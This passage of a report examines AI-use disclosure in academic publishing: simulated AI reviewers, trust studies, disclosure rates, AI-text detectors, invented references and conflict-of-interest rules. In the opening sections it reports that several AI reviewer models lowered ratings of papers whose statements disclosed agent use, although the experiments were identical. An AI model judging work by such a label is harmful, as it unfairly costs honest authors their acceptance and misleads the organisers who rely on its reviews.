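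Sonnet's strictness helps explain why so few lowered ratings did so much damage. It rated only about 17% of the papers, or about 26, weak accept or better. Its average rating of 4.29 implies that it rated most of the others borderline reject, the next level down. The simulated conference therefore accepts the top 26 and fills about 15 more places at random from the more than one hundred papers rated borderline reject. A paper that drops from weak accept to borderline reject goes from certain acceptance to roughly a one in eight chance, and one that drops from borderline reject to reject loses that chance.

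Argon's average drop was two and a half times as large as Sonnet's, yet it caused slightly fewer extra rejections. Sonnet was more consistent, giving the same paper two different ratings in only about 6% of cases when it supplied only ratings. When a reviewer is less consistent, more papers lose their places by chance, so fewer of the losses can be attributed to the statement.

The effect of an AI-use statement depends heavily on how a venue reads Jev's output. Suppose Jev gives a paper a 60% chance of deserving an 8 and a 40% chance of deserving a 6. Its most likely rating is 8, and its expected rating, the average weighted by probability, is 7.2. If a statement shifts the chances to 55% and 45%, the most likely rating is still 8, but the expected rating falls to 7.1. On the real papers, the agent statement lowered the expected rating for 144 of 150. Many accepted papers were just above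 the cut-off, so ranking by expected rating instead of most likely rating raised the extra rejections from 13 to 77 percentage points on the same reviews. No ordinary review form allows a 7.1, but an organiser who wanted to avoid ties could easily choose to rank papers this way.

The conference has a fixed number of places, so a paper loses its place only by falling relative to the others. If all 150 authors reported an agent and every paper lost exactly one level, the same 41 papers would still be rated best. In the simulation, one author discloses an agent and the other 149 report no AI, which is close to the worst case for that author. Conditions at ICLR may be close to this, because only 24 of the 159 classified statements described an agent. Universal disclosure wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because Sonnet lowered its ratings of some papers and left most unchanged.

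### What the experiment can't separate

Each level of AI use had only one wording, so the reviewers may have reacted to the wording as much as to the level. The agent statement was also blunter than most real ones. It said that AI planned and ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step. Real authors usually report one or two such tasks and write that AI "assisted". The penalties may therefore overstate what a typical author would face, but authors who plainly describe an agent's work could reasonably expect similar ones.

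The AI-author statement was the only one reporting AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the content. Some of the penalty may be for that omission. This would matter in practice, because 77% of the statements at ICLR 2026 had no declaration of responsibility, according to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026).

The language models ran at low reasoning effort, and none of the reviewers came from OpenAI. A single AI reviewer also affects the outcome far more in the simulation than it would at a real conference. If one of four reviewers lowers a score by a full level, the paper's average falls by only half a point, and an area chair may discount the outlier. The chair would have good reason to, because the six reviewers disagreed widely about which papers were better, with rank correlations between different models'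 ratings ranging from 0.15 to 0.66 (1 would mean the same order).

Even with these limits, the main contrast is fairly convincing. A sentence about polishing or debugging did not affect how the models judged a paper, but a sentence about an agent did for several of them, even though the experiments were identical.

### Trusting the person or the paper

Human readers often think less of people who admit to using AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. Participants who used AI a lot reacted the same way. Trust also fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human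 had checked the result.

Making disclosure mandatory doesn't seem to help either. The journal that published the experiments reports in *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)* that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to a loss of perceived legitimacy, because people see AI use as a departure from how the work ought to be done. If so, the penalty might fade as AI use becomes normal, as Reimann expects it may.

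These experiments test the effect of the label, which makes them more relevant than many studies of AI-written papers. But they measure trust in a person, while a double-blind reviewer is supposed to rate a paper without knowing who wrote it. Students also have personal reasons to care who grades their work. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 people for their impressions of authors across six kinds of communication. Learning of AI involvement generally made the authors seem less trustworthy, competent and likeable. The effect was strongest in social and personal writing, where readers missed human sincerity, which few people look for in a paper on training algorithms.

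The penalty is less consistent in settings closer to research. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blog content in eleven countries, found that readers did not distrust AI-generated text when they learned who or what had written it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* found that only some kinds of AI disclosure lowered trust among news readers, and that about two-thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures. Assuming that disclosure would lower review scores by 16% or 20% would therefore be rash.

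### Did the label change, or the text?

Researchers studying AI-written abstracts can test whether people judge the writing itself differently, or whether knowing its source changes their judgment. Only the second question applies to AI-use statements. To answer it, researchers have to show different readers the same text with different labels, as Leysen and colleagues did with their models.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 297 participants revised abstracts of computer science papers, some written by the papers' authors and some by GPT-4o. Half the participants knew the source. Three reviewers then compared each revised abstract with the published one and voted to accept or reject it. When the participants hadn't known the source, the reviewers accepted 73.0% of the abstracts originally written by people and 70.6% of those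 originally written by GPT-4o. When the participants had known, the figures were 73.6% and 77.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Because the experiment varied what the participants knew about the source, it doesn't directly test how reviewers respond to an AI-use statement.

However, only the people revising the abstracts learned their source, and the reviewers never did. The result suggests that a revised AI abstract can satisfy reviewers about as well as a revised human one, but it can't show how those reviewers would have responded to an AI-use statement.

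Hadan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Great AI Witch Hunt*, also varied only the text, so their experiment provides no evidence about the effect of labels. They showed 17 experienced reviewers in human–computer interaction the original abstracts of published papers alongside versions that Google's Gemini had paraphrased or generated. The reviewers knew that AI might have produced some of the abstracts, but not which. Their ratings for accuracy, reliability, honesty, clarity and persuasiveness didn't differ significantly between the versions. With 17 people, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so the result is weak evidence that the writing made no difference.

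Akpinar and colleagues, whose finding that readers liked labelled abstracts better seems to contradict the other research, varied both the text and what readers knew about it. The 69 readers in *LLM or Human?* (2026), some of whom knew each abstract's source while the others had to guess it, rated their agreement with statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy", on a scale from −2 to 2. These are the average scores for trust:

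| Abstract | Readers who knew the source | Readers who guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Edited by a model | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Generated by a model | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness itself may create trust, but having to guess may also have reduced it. People who had to guess looked for signs of AI writing, judging by their comments, while people who knew the source paid more attention to results and evidence. Every group had to think about AI while reading the abstracts, so the experiment has no equivalent of a reviewer who sees no statement.

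As the table shows, knowing the source raised trust by 0.40 points for human-written abstracts and 0.55 for edited ones, but by only 0.03 for generated ones. Readers who had to guess the source gave the generated abstracts the highest average. Compared with the other two labels, "generated by a model" seems to have lowered trust by about half a point. This resembles the pattern among the AI reviewers, whose scores fell for AI authorship but did not change for editing. But the groups of readers were small, the researchers don't report a test of the half-point difference, and the abstracts were generated by Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model.

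Records of real decisions are also hard to interpret because papers that use AI may differ from other papers in quality or type. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) reports lower ratings for papers containing detected AI text, but detected text isn't a declaration of AI use, and those papers may simply be weaker. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) examined 82,829 submissions to 13 medical journals, 2,257 of which declared AI use, and compared editorial decisions, among other things. Letters and opinion pieces were more likely to declare AI use than research articles. Journals may accept letters and research articles at different rates regardless of declarations, so a gap in acceptance wouldn't show that the declaration caused it.

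Leysen and colleagues found no test of how disclosing AI use affects human reviewers' judgments, and nobody seems to have run one since. The best guess from related evidence is that disclosing ordinary AI editing lowers reviewers' ratings little or not at all, while disclosing that AI did most of the work lowers them by an unknown amount.

### What reviewers are told to do with the statement

Venues that require a statement could at least tell reviewers how to use it. None of the ten organisations whose policies Li checked in April 2026 did so, not even Wiley, the only one to rule out rejection for AI use. None had a special complaints procedure for authors who thought a reviewer had held a statement against them.

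All of the organisations had a position on whether reviewers may use AI themselves, so they weren't reluctant to regulate reviewers in general. ICLR also told reviewers in its 2026 guide to alert the area chair if they suspected that authors were hiding AI use, but reviewers weren't told what to do when a paper disclosed it honestly.

Without guidance, reviewers may penalise an AI-use statement for different reasons. Li distinguishes between reviewers who take AI use as a sign that the author is lazy or less capable and those who object to AI on principle, for instance because of its possible effect on academic jobs. Others may reasonably doubt an experiment that an AI agent ran. One reviewer could therefore take two points off a paper for a statement that another would not penalise at all.

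The research community most wants disclosure from authors who have the most to lose by admitting their AI use. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey of 109 computer science researchers, respondents considered disclosure more necessary when AI had done most of the work under loose supervision than when people had done most of it and checked the output closely.

### Guidance, withholding and testing

Li would have venues ban penalties that reviewers don't tie to a specific concern, and tell reviewers that disclosing AI use shows honesty but reveals nothing about the quality of the research. The ban is sensible, but the advice goes too far. Filling in a mandatory section shows only that authors can follow instructions, and a vague or false statement doesn't deserve credit for honesty. Reviewers should also take it into account when authors disclose that nobody checked an agent's code.

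More useful guidance would connect the statement to something a reviewer can do. A reviewer would do nothing differently if authors report that AI edited the prose. If they report that an agent ran the experiments, the reviewer would look at the code and the split between training and test data, or ask for them. The reviewer would lower the score only for a fault or missing evidence, and would name it in the review so that an area chair can see whether the objection concerns the paper or the tool.

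Such guidance is easy to give, but it may not work, because a reviewer who dislikes AI can nearly always cite some other weakness. Schilke and Reimann's participants still distrusted people who had used AI only for proofreading, which suggests that reassurance has limited effect. For AI reviewers, organisers could add the guidance to the model's instructions and measure whether the penalty disappears, which Leysen and colleagues didn't try.

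Withholding the AI-use statement from reviewers would be more reliable, but someone else would then have to check any experiments an agent ran, and the methods section may still mention the agent. Withholding it is especially easy with an AI reviewer, because the organisers can delete the statement before they pass on the file.

A venue that wants to keep showing the statement to an AI reviewer can first test for disclosure bias. It would take a sample of papers, make one version of each with a no-AI statement and one with an agent statement, and have the model review each version twice. For 150 papers, the 600 reviews would cost about $35 at the average price in Leysen and colleagues' experiment, or about $175 with Sonnet. The organisers should count changed decisions as well as average the ratings, and they should rank the papers as they intend to rank real submissions. A sample of 150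 is rather small for this, as the wide interval around Sonnet's 18 percentage points shows. Quadrupling the sample would roughly halve the width of the interval, for a few hundred dollars more.

Testing human reviewers takes more organisation, since nobody can review the same paper afresh twice. A conference could instead hide the AI-use section from a random half of each paper's reviewers, much as the WSDM organisers did with authors' names. An 80% chance of detecting an average penalty of 0.2 points would require about 800 papers that report an agent, each with one reviewer who saw the statement and one who didn't. This assumes that the gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper has a standard deviation of 2 points. If 15% of ICLR's 56,000 submissions report an agent, as in the sample, the conference has about ten times as many as it needs. Every paper would have the same number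 of reviewers in each group, so the test wouldn't put any author at a disadvantage.

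## Do authors report their AI use, and can it be checked?

An author who expects an honest statement about AI use to count against them may omit it or understate their use. In published papers, disclosure is much rarer than AI use appears to be. The size of the gap depends on how researchers measured disclosure and use, and on what authors thought they had to report.

### Seventy-six statements in 75,000 papers

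*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found the widest gap. In January 2025, He and Bu looked for AI policies at 5,114 highly cited journals. About 70% had one, and nearly all of these policies allowed AI but required authors to disclose its use.

He and Bu estimated how much authors used AI by counting adjectives in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers. Language models use some adjectives far more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of abstracts written by people and 11% of those written by a model. If it appears in 3% of this year's abstracts, a mixture of 80% human and 20% AI text would explain the figure, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. He and Bu looked for the mixture that best fit all the adjectives at once. This method gives an estimate for a large group of papers but can't be used to determine whether any single paper was written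 with AI.

To measure disclosure, He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and had a language model discard passages about AI as a research method. Only 76 papers, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. By the first quarter of 2025 the rate had risen to 0.43%. They estimated that about 40 papers used AI that quarter for every one that disclosed it, which implies that roughly 17% of papers used AI.

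The 40 to 1 ratio may include papers that broke no rule, because some journals exempt light polishing and the word counts can't distinguish a polished abstract from a drafted one. The search may also have missed some disclosures, since the 76 statements came from methods sections and acknowledgements, and some journals, such as Elsevier's, ask for a separate declaration. Even if the search missed nine out of ten disclosures, four papers would still have used AI for each one that disclosed it.

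AI use grew about equally fast in journals with and without a policy. He and Bu conclude that the policies have largely failed to restrain it, but a disclosure rule isn't meant to reduce AI use. Whether it leads authors to disclose is more relevant here, and the study has only weak evidence on this. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, about what one would expect if policies made no difference, since 70% of the journals had one. But 76 papers is a small sample, and the study has no record of when each journal adopted its policy.

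### What authors tell medical journals

Some medical publishers ask every author at submission whether they used AI. The BMJ Group has done so since April 2024. In *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues examined 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 of the group's journals in 2024 and found that 5.7% disclosed AI use. Perlis and colleagues later extended their study of the 13 JAMA Network journals to more than 105,000 manuscripts, of which 3.3% disclosed AI use, according to *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a MedPage Today report on both studies. The JAMA Network rate rose from 1.7% in August 2023 to 6.0% in October 2025. At both publishers, most authors who disclosed AI use had used it to improve their language.

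AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% disclosure rate with earlier surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers reported using AI. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a researcher who used AI for one paper in five can truthfully answer yes to a survey and no on four of the five submission forms. Perlis told MedPage Today that AI use was "absolutely underreported", which is probably right, but neither study measured how many of the manuscripts it examined had involved AI.

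The American Association for Cancer Research used the detector Pangram to check submissions to its journals for AI-generated text. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that Pangram flagged 23% of the abstracts and 10% of the methods sections submitted in 2024. The publisher required disclosure, but fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, according to an extract from *Nature* reproduced in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). That share probably refers to authors whose text Pangram had flagged.

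### Thirteen thousand statements from computer science

Disclosure is much more common in computer science, where Mohapatra and Pruthi compared what venues ask for, what researchers want to know and what authors write.

Researchers began by checking the policies of 65 leading conferences in January 2026 and again in May. Only 35 had a policy on disclosing AI use, and 29 of those were closely based on the policy of one of the field's professional societies, most often ACM. The societies had barely changed their policies since 2023, and none gave specific guidance on what details a disclosure statement should contain.

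Mohapatra and Pruthi then asked 109 computer science researchers to rate 21 research tasks from 1 (no need to disclose AI use) to 5 (always necessary). The average was 2.95, close to the midpoint, but opinions varied widely. Generating synthetic data scored highest at 4.02, followed at a distance by tasks such as proposing hypotheses (3.54), creating or editing code (2.96) and finding relevant literature (2.46). Ratings rose by about half a point when AI did most of the work and fell by nearly as much when people did. The full swing between those two cases is larger than the difference between hypotheses and code. A disclosure rule based only on the task therefore ignores how much of the work AI did, which matters a good deal to readers. The respondents came through professional networks and mailing lists, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

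For the last part, a language model extracted the AI-use statements from 19,525 ICLR 2026 submissions and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. It found 13,867 statements, in 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers. They mostly covered the uses that respondents cared about least:

| Task | Average rating | ICLR statements that mention it | EMNLP statements that mention it |
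|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

The mismatch doesn't prove that authors were hiding the important uses. Honest statements would show much the same pattern, because nearly everyone edits a paper and few people need synthetic data. Nobody knows how many papers used AI for each task, which is the information needed to detect concealment.

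The content of the statements is harder to excuse. Most respondents (71%) wanted authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones. About half of the ICLR statements listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI. Respondents valued this detail least, but Mohapatra and Pruthi include it in their own template.

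They also found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. Shared authors don't explain the repetition, and Pangram flags the text as AI-generated. The statement says that a language model only polished the writing and had no part in the ideas or experiments. The papers' authors evidently didn't write it to describe their own work, though it could still be true of all 95 papers. A standard template will make such copying harder to notice, because honest statements will look alike too.

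### From the survey to the ICLR 2027 lists

Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that venues require disclosure for tasks that score at least 3.5, recommend it for those from 2.5 to 3.5, and leave it optional for the rest. Only three tasks would then require disclosure: generating synthetic data, developing theories and proposing hypotheses.

ICLR's lists for 2027 are stricter than the survey's results but closely resemble them. Eight tasks in the survey scored significantly higher than the task in the middle of the ranking, and all eight have counterparts among the 12 that ICLR requires authors to report. The other 13 tasks have counterparts among the 16 that ICLR recommends reporting. ICLR's model wording also follows the researchers' template, including its example of a manual literature survey.

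This probably explains some oddities in ICLR's rules. The required list includes translation but not drafting, which matches how the survey respondents ranked them. ICLR seems to have added four required tasks of its own, three about mathematics and one about implementing methods, although writing code scored too low in the survey to be required.

### Why the rates run from 0.1% to 64%

*The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports such statements in 51 of 2,046 articles.

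| Papers | Share that disclosed AI use | Where authors disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 75,172 published papers, 2023 to 2025 | 0.1% | Methods or acknowledgements |
| 2,046 medical education articles | 2.5% | Statement in the article |
| Over 105,000 JAMA Network submissions, 2023 to 2025 | 3.3% | Answer to a required question |
| 25,114 BMJ Group submissions, 2024 | 5.7% | Answer to a required question |
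| 3,216 accepted EMNLP papers, 2025 | 40% | Checklist or paper |
| 19,525 ICLR submissions, autumn 2025 | 64% | Paper |

Asking authors directly about AI use helps, since both medical publishers that did so got far more disclosures than He and Bu found in print. But neither direct questions nor timing can explain the gap in disclosure rates between medicine and computer science. JAMA Network's rate was still only 6% in the month after ICLR's 2026 deadline.

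Computer scientists use AI more than biomedical researchers, but not ten times more. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno cite estimates that AI was used in up to 22% of computer science papers and at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024.

Much of the difference probably comes from what authors count as use. In 2026, ICLR asked about any use, including grammar, and nearly all of its statements mention editing. Only about 10% of all ICLR submissions disclosed help with code (16.1% of the 64%), close to the medical rates. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals require disclosure when AI revises or edits a text but not when it checks the grammar, and that the line between the two is unclear. An author who asks a chatbot to fix a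 paragraph's English could reasonably think that either rule applies. Perlis and his co-authors similarly write in *Author AI Disclosure*, their reply to a reader, that authors may differ over which uses they should disclose.

Glynn, a critic quoted in Bradford's *The Scientist* report on He and Bu's study, wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" from disclosure because nobody can say where it ends. Ending the exemption would make the rule clearer, but it would also produce more of the disclosure statements that readers find least useful.

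Penalties may also affect whether authors report AI use. ICLR had threatened to reject papers for undisclosed AI use, and it publishes every submission, so anyone can compare a paper with its disclosure statement.

More venues now require authors to report their AI use. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, announced in November that two medical journals, *JCI* and *JCI Insight*, now require a statement on AI use in every published paper. They add that authors should not be penalized for using AI. As the 95 identical statements suggest, authors can fill in a compulsory section without reporting their AI use accurately.

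### How well detectors recognise AI text

A venue that doubts a statement about AI use can run the paper through an AI-text detector. The best commercial detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, summarises Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas's audit of four detectors on 1,992 passages. Pangram, a commercial detector, made almost no errors on passages of medium length or longer. A free detector based on the language model RoBERTa wrongly flagged 30% to 78% of human text, depending on the setting. The audit covered news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, but no academic papers.

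Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested AI detectors on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT, a third of them scientific. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. The detectors also caught nearly every passage that a model had written from a simple prompt. But when Epoch AI showed a model five passages by a scientist and asked it to imitate the style, each detector missed about a quarter of the results or slightly more.

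A detector can also fail on text from a new model. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models, released between 2023 and 2026, rewrite abstracts from the journal PNAS. They trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. For 18 of 20 newer models, detectors trained on the same company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 27% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary had changed most. Running a separate detector for each of the 23 models caught almost all the rewrites, but flagged about one in eight human abstracts.

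Pangram flagged almost no human abstracts in the same study, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. A clean result therefore means little unless one knows which model the author might have used. Pangram has since retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, so even these recent figures don't cover the product venues use now.

### Edited and non-native writing

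Text that people wrote and AI polished is the hardest case, because a detector may not measure what a rule covers. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues tested Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts. Neither flagged any original from 2013 to 2015. After a Google model polished the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures after polishing were 80% and 49%.

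These flags correctly show that AI changed the wording, but under a rule that allows polishing, the flagged authors did nothing wrong. However, the instructions were to rewrite the prose and make it sound more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar. The NeurIPS chairs found no flags in a small test of light copy-editing.

Pangram also flagged unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025 at different rates by field, with 2% flagged in chemistry and 27% in theology. Theologians may use AI more, or their ordinary prose may look more like a model's. Karr and colleagues can't tell which, because they don't know how the authors worked.

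The risk of having human-written text flagged as AI-generated varies widely between detectors for non-native writers. Park and colleagues compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native authors with versions that professional editors had corrected. On texts from before ChatGPT, editing raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32% and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Four of the 13 detectors stayed below 1% before and after editing. Park and colleagues tested only publicly available detectors, so the results don't show how Pangram or GPTZero would do. They also had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts.

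The risk of a false accusation also depends on which detector labels a venue acts on. Some detectors have a "mixed" category for text that seems partly human and partly AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university applicants' essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled these essays as AI. When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. Pangram's rate was also much higher with "mixed" labels included. Acting on those labels would catch more partial AI use, but it would also flag more people who used no AI.

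### Twenty thousand papers and a low error rate

Evanko and Di Natale's detector flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT, which gives a realistic error rate for academic papers of 0.22%. If a conference received 20,000 papers and nobody had used AI, that rate would mean 44 false accusations. Acting only on the detector's most confident results, which included 7 of the abstracts, would reduce this to about eight. A 1% error rate would mean 200.

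How likely an accusation is to be right also depends on how many authors used AI. If half of the 20,000 did and the detector catches 70% of them, it flags 7,000 papers correctly and 22 wrongly, so a flag is almost certainly right. If only 200 did, the same detector catches 140 of them and wrongly flags 44 of the other 19,800 papers, so nearly a quarter of the accusations are false.

The first case is closer to the situation at a large machine learning conference. But these calculations assume that any use of AI breaks the rules. Suppose the conference allows polishing, and of the 10,000 authors who used AI, 9,000 only polished their text while 1,000 had a model write it. In Karr and colleagues' test, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts that the model had polished and 97% of the abstracts that it had written from the article. At these rates, Pangram would flag about 5,800 authors who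 had followed the rules and 970 who had broken them.

A real venue could do much better by testing whole papers and acting only when most of the text triggers the detector, as NeurIPS did. Still, authors who used AI within the rules face a far greater risk than those who used none. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that an AI-use statement can help such authors, because they wrote it before anyone accused them.

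### Looking for references that don't exist

ICLR used detectors more cautiously in 2026. The program chairs ran them on all submissions and told area chairs which papers seemed to contain a lot of AI text. ICLR had announced that it would act only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

The chairs then looked for invented references in every paper. Software extracted each reference and searched for it in several bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated the title of a paper that wasn't in English. An area chair therefore checked each flagged reference, and the program chairs then checked it again by hand. At least three people looked at every flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected all papers confirmed to contain invented references and let the authors appeal.

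ICLR reports the total number of papers it rejected for all violations, but not how many it rejected for invented references. GPTZero, which sells software for finding such references and worked with the chairs, scanned 300 submissions and reported that 50 had confirmed invented references. If those 300 were typical, more than 3,000 of the 19,525 submissions would have had at least one, so either the sample was unusual or ICLR missed most of them. GPTZero expected to find hundreds.

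*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, shows why people have to confirm the software's results. Researchers checked 464 references that software had flagged as suspicious and could verify only 30 as invented, in 14 papers. They were deliberately conservative, so some of the other 434 may also have been invented. Still, rejecting papers based on the software's results alone would have punished many authors for typing errors or obscure sources.

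Reviewers don't catch all invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found them in about 300 of 17,842 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, or 1.7%. Reviewers for ACL 2026 spotted many, but during final checks ACL found them in more than 100 other papers it had already accepted.

An invented reference is better evidence than a detector score because a wrongly accused author can disprove the charge. If ICLR wrongly says a reference is invented, the author only has to produce the cited paper, but an author whose text gets a high detector score may have no way to prove who wrote it.

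### What is left unchecked

A detector score is evidence about where a paper's wording came from, not about whether the authors understood the paper or had the ideas themselves. An invented reference shows that somebody was careless, whether or not they disclosed their AI use. But an accurate bibliography doesn't show that anybody was careful, because a tool that looks up its sources can produce one for a paper that nobody has read.

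Neither check can show what AI did in the research. An author could have an agent choose the hypothesis, generate the data and run the experiments, then write up the results by hand with real references. That paper would pass both checks, even if the author disclosed only help with grammar. Yet synthetic data and new hypotheses are among the uses that Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents most wanted authors to disclose. A venue has to take the author's word about these uses unless it asks for records of the work, such as the prompts and outputs that Elsevier wants authors to keep. An author could edit those records too, but faking a consistent record of a whole project takes much more effort than leaving a use out of a disclosure statement.

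## Do conflict-of-interest rules still work when models write and review?

Conflict checks depend on honest reporting, as AI-use statements do, and on a definition of what to report. The usual definitions cover people and their employers but omit a company whose product wrote part of the paper and perhaps part of the review.

### What NeurIPS asks people to declare

NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* for 2026 defines two kinds of conflict, which authors, reviewers and chairs enter in their OpenReview profiles. One is institutional, and it applies when two people list the same institution within the last three years. Sabbaticals and consulting for a day a week both count.

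Personal conflicts include family ties, other close relationships, and those between doctoral students and their supervisors. People who co-wrote an original research article in the last three years also have a conflict, though a perspective piece doesn't count. Anyone with another tie that would seriously compromise fairness can declare it to the program chairs alone. If the chairs doubt the claim, they may ask an ethics committee to investigate it confidentially, since someone could invent a conflict to avoid a strict reviewer.

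NeurIPS doesn't let reviewers hand a paper to a student or colleague who isn't registered as a reviewer. It says that it can't check an unregistered person's conflicts of interest, and that the person couldn't take part in the discussion of the paper.

Authors declare funding and competing interests only in the final version of an accepted paper. Funding includes any outside support for the work in the 36 months before submission, including hardware, cloud computing and help with programming. Competing interests are other financial relationships of any size from the same period that people might think influenced the paper, such as lecture fees and travel support.

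### One paper and two reviewers

Suppose three university researchers have a company's language model write most of a paper and its code. One potential reviewer, Ana, works for that company. Another, Ben, would use the same model to help with his review. None of the researchers has ever worked for the company, so the reviewer-assignment software finds no overlap in affiliations and can assign the paper to both Ana and Ben.

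The outcome changes if there are other ties between these people:

| Tie | Under the NeurIPS rules |
|---|---|
| An author consulted for the company a day a week two years ago | Ana can't review the paper |
| Ana and an author published a research article together two years ago | Ana can't review the paper |
| Ana and an author published one together four years ago | No conflict |
| The company paid an author to give a lecture last year | Appears in the final version |
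| The company gave the team free use of its model | Appears in the final version |
| The team paid for the model like any other customer | No declaration |
| Ben reviews with the model that wrote the paper | No declaration |

The first two rows assume that everyone's profile is complete. If NeurIPS rejects the paper, the lecture fee and the free use are never disclosed, because there is no final version to disclose them in.

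Ana's job may matter little, even though it sounds like the more serious problem. NeurIPS doesn't require authors to disclose who or what wrote the text, so she may not know that her employer's model was involved, and a tie she doesn't know about can't sway her. Even if she knew, she would be like a Microsoft employee reviewing a paper typed in Word, which few people would object to. Her employer does have an interest when the paper is about its product, such as when it compares the company's model with a rival's. Ana would then have a conflict even if the authors had written every word themselves. The NeurIPS definitions don't mention this case either.

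Ben's case is unusual at NeurIPS. In 2026, as part of an experiment, the conference told reviewers to use only a model that it would supply, and only on some of their papers. NeurIPS says it did this to protect confidential papers and to learn where models help. The organisers therefore also know which model each reviewer was allowed to use. But if that model was used to write the paper, the same overlap will affect every other paper written with it.

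### Donated credits

Companies often support research by donating computing time or credits for using their models. Suppose a company gives a research team $20,000 in credits, and the team uses them to test the company's model against two competitors. The team can run the donor's model many times for free and adjust its instructions until it does well, but has to pay for every run of the other two. The team could favour the donor without meaning to, because it gave the donor's model more attempts.

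A reviewer who knew about the donated credits would ask how many attempts each model had, but at NeurIPS the authors don't declare them until the reviewers have finished. Readers of the published paper can take the credits into account, but by then NeurIPS has accepted the paper with its comparison.

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* handles this better. Authors must disclose relevant financial conflicts when they submit; ICML's example is industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's own product. Only the program chairs and the integrity chair see the disclosure. They may pass on limited details relevant to judging the paper, while taking care not to reveal the authors. The final version of the paper then includes a short summary for readers.

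A few chairs can't closely examine the disclosures of more than 20,000 papers, but software could do part of the work by comparing donors with reviewers' employers, much as it already compares institutions. That would keep Ana from reviewing the model comparison. The remaining reviewers could read that "a company whose model this paper tests donated computing", so they would know what to check without being given the donor's name. This would hardly be worth the trouble for a pure mathematics paper, where the credits only paid for drafting.

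### Models as reviewers

The same kind of gift can support reviewing. AAAI, a large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the reviews in less than a day, at under $1 per paper. OpenAI sponsored the conference and donated the credits. A second OpenAI model checked the reviews for problems, and people inspected those it flagged.

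A NeurIPS author would have to declare a donation like this. The donation doesn't show that GPT-5 favoured papers that praised OpenAI's products, and AAAI limited the possible harm by keeping scores and recommendations out of the AI reviews and not using them to replace human reviewers. In a survey, only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who responded about an AI review agreed that it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Still, some submissions to an AI conference will be about OpenAI's models or its competitors', and AAAI could have used another company's model to review those.

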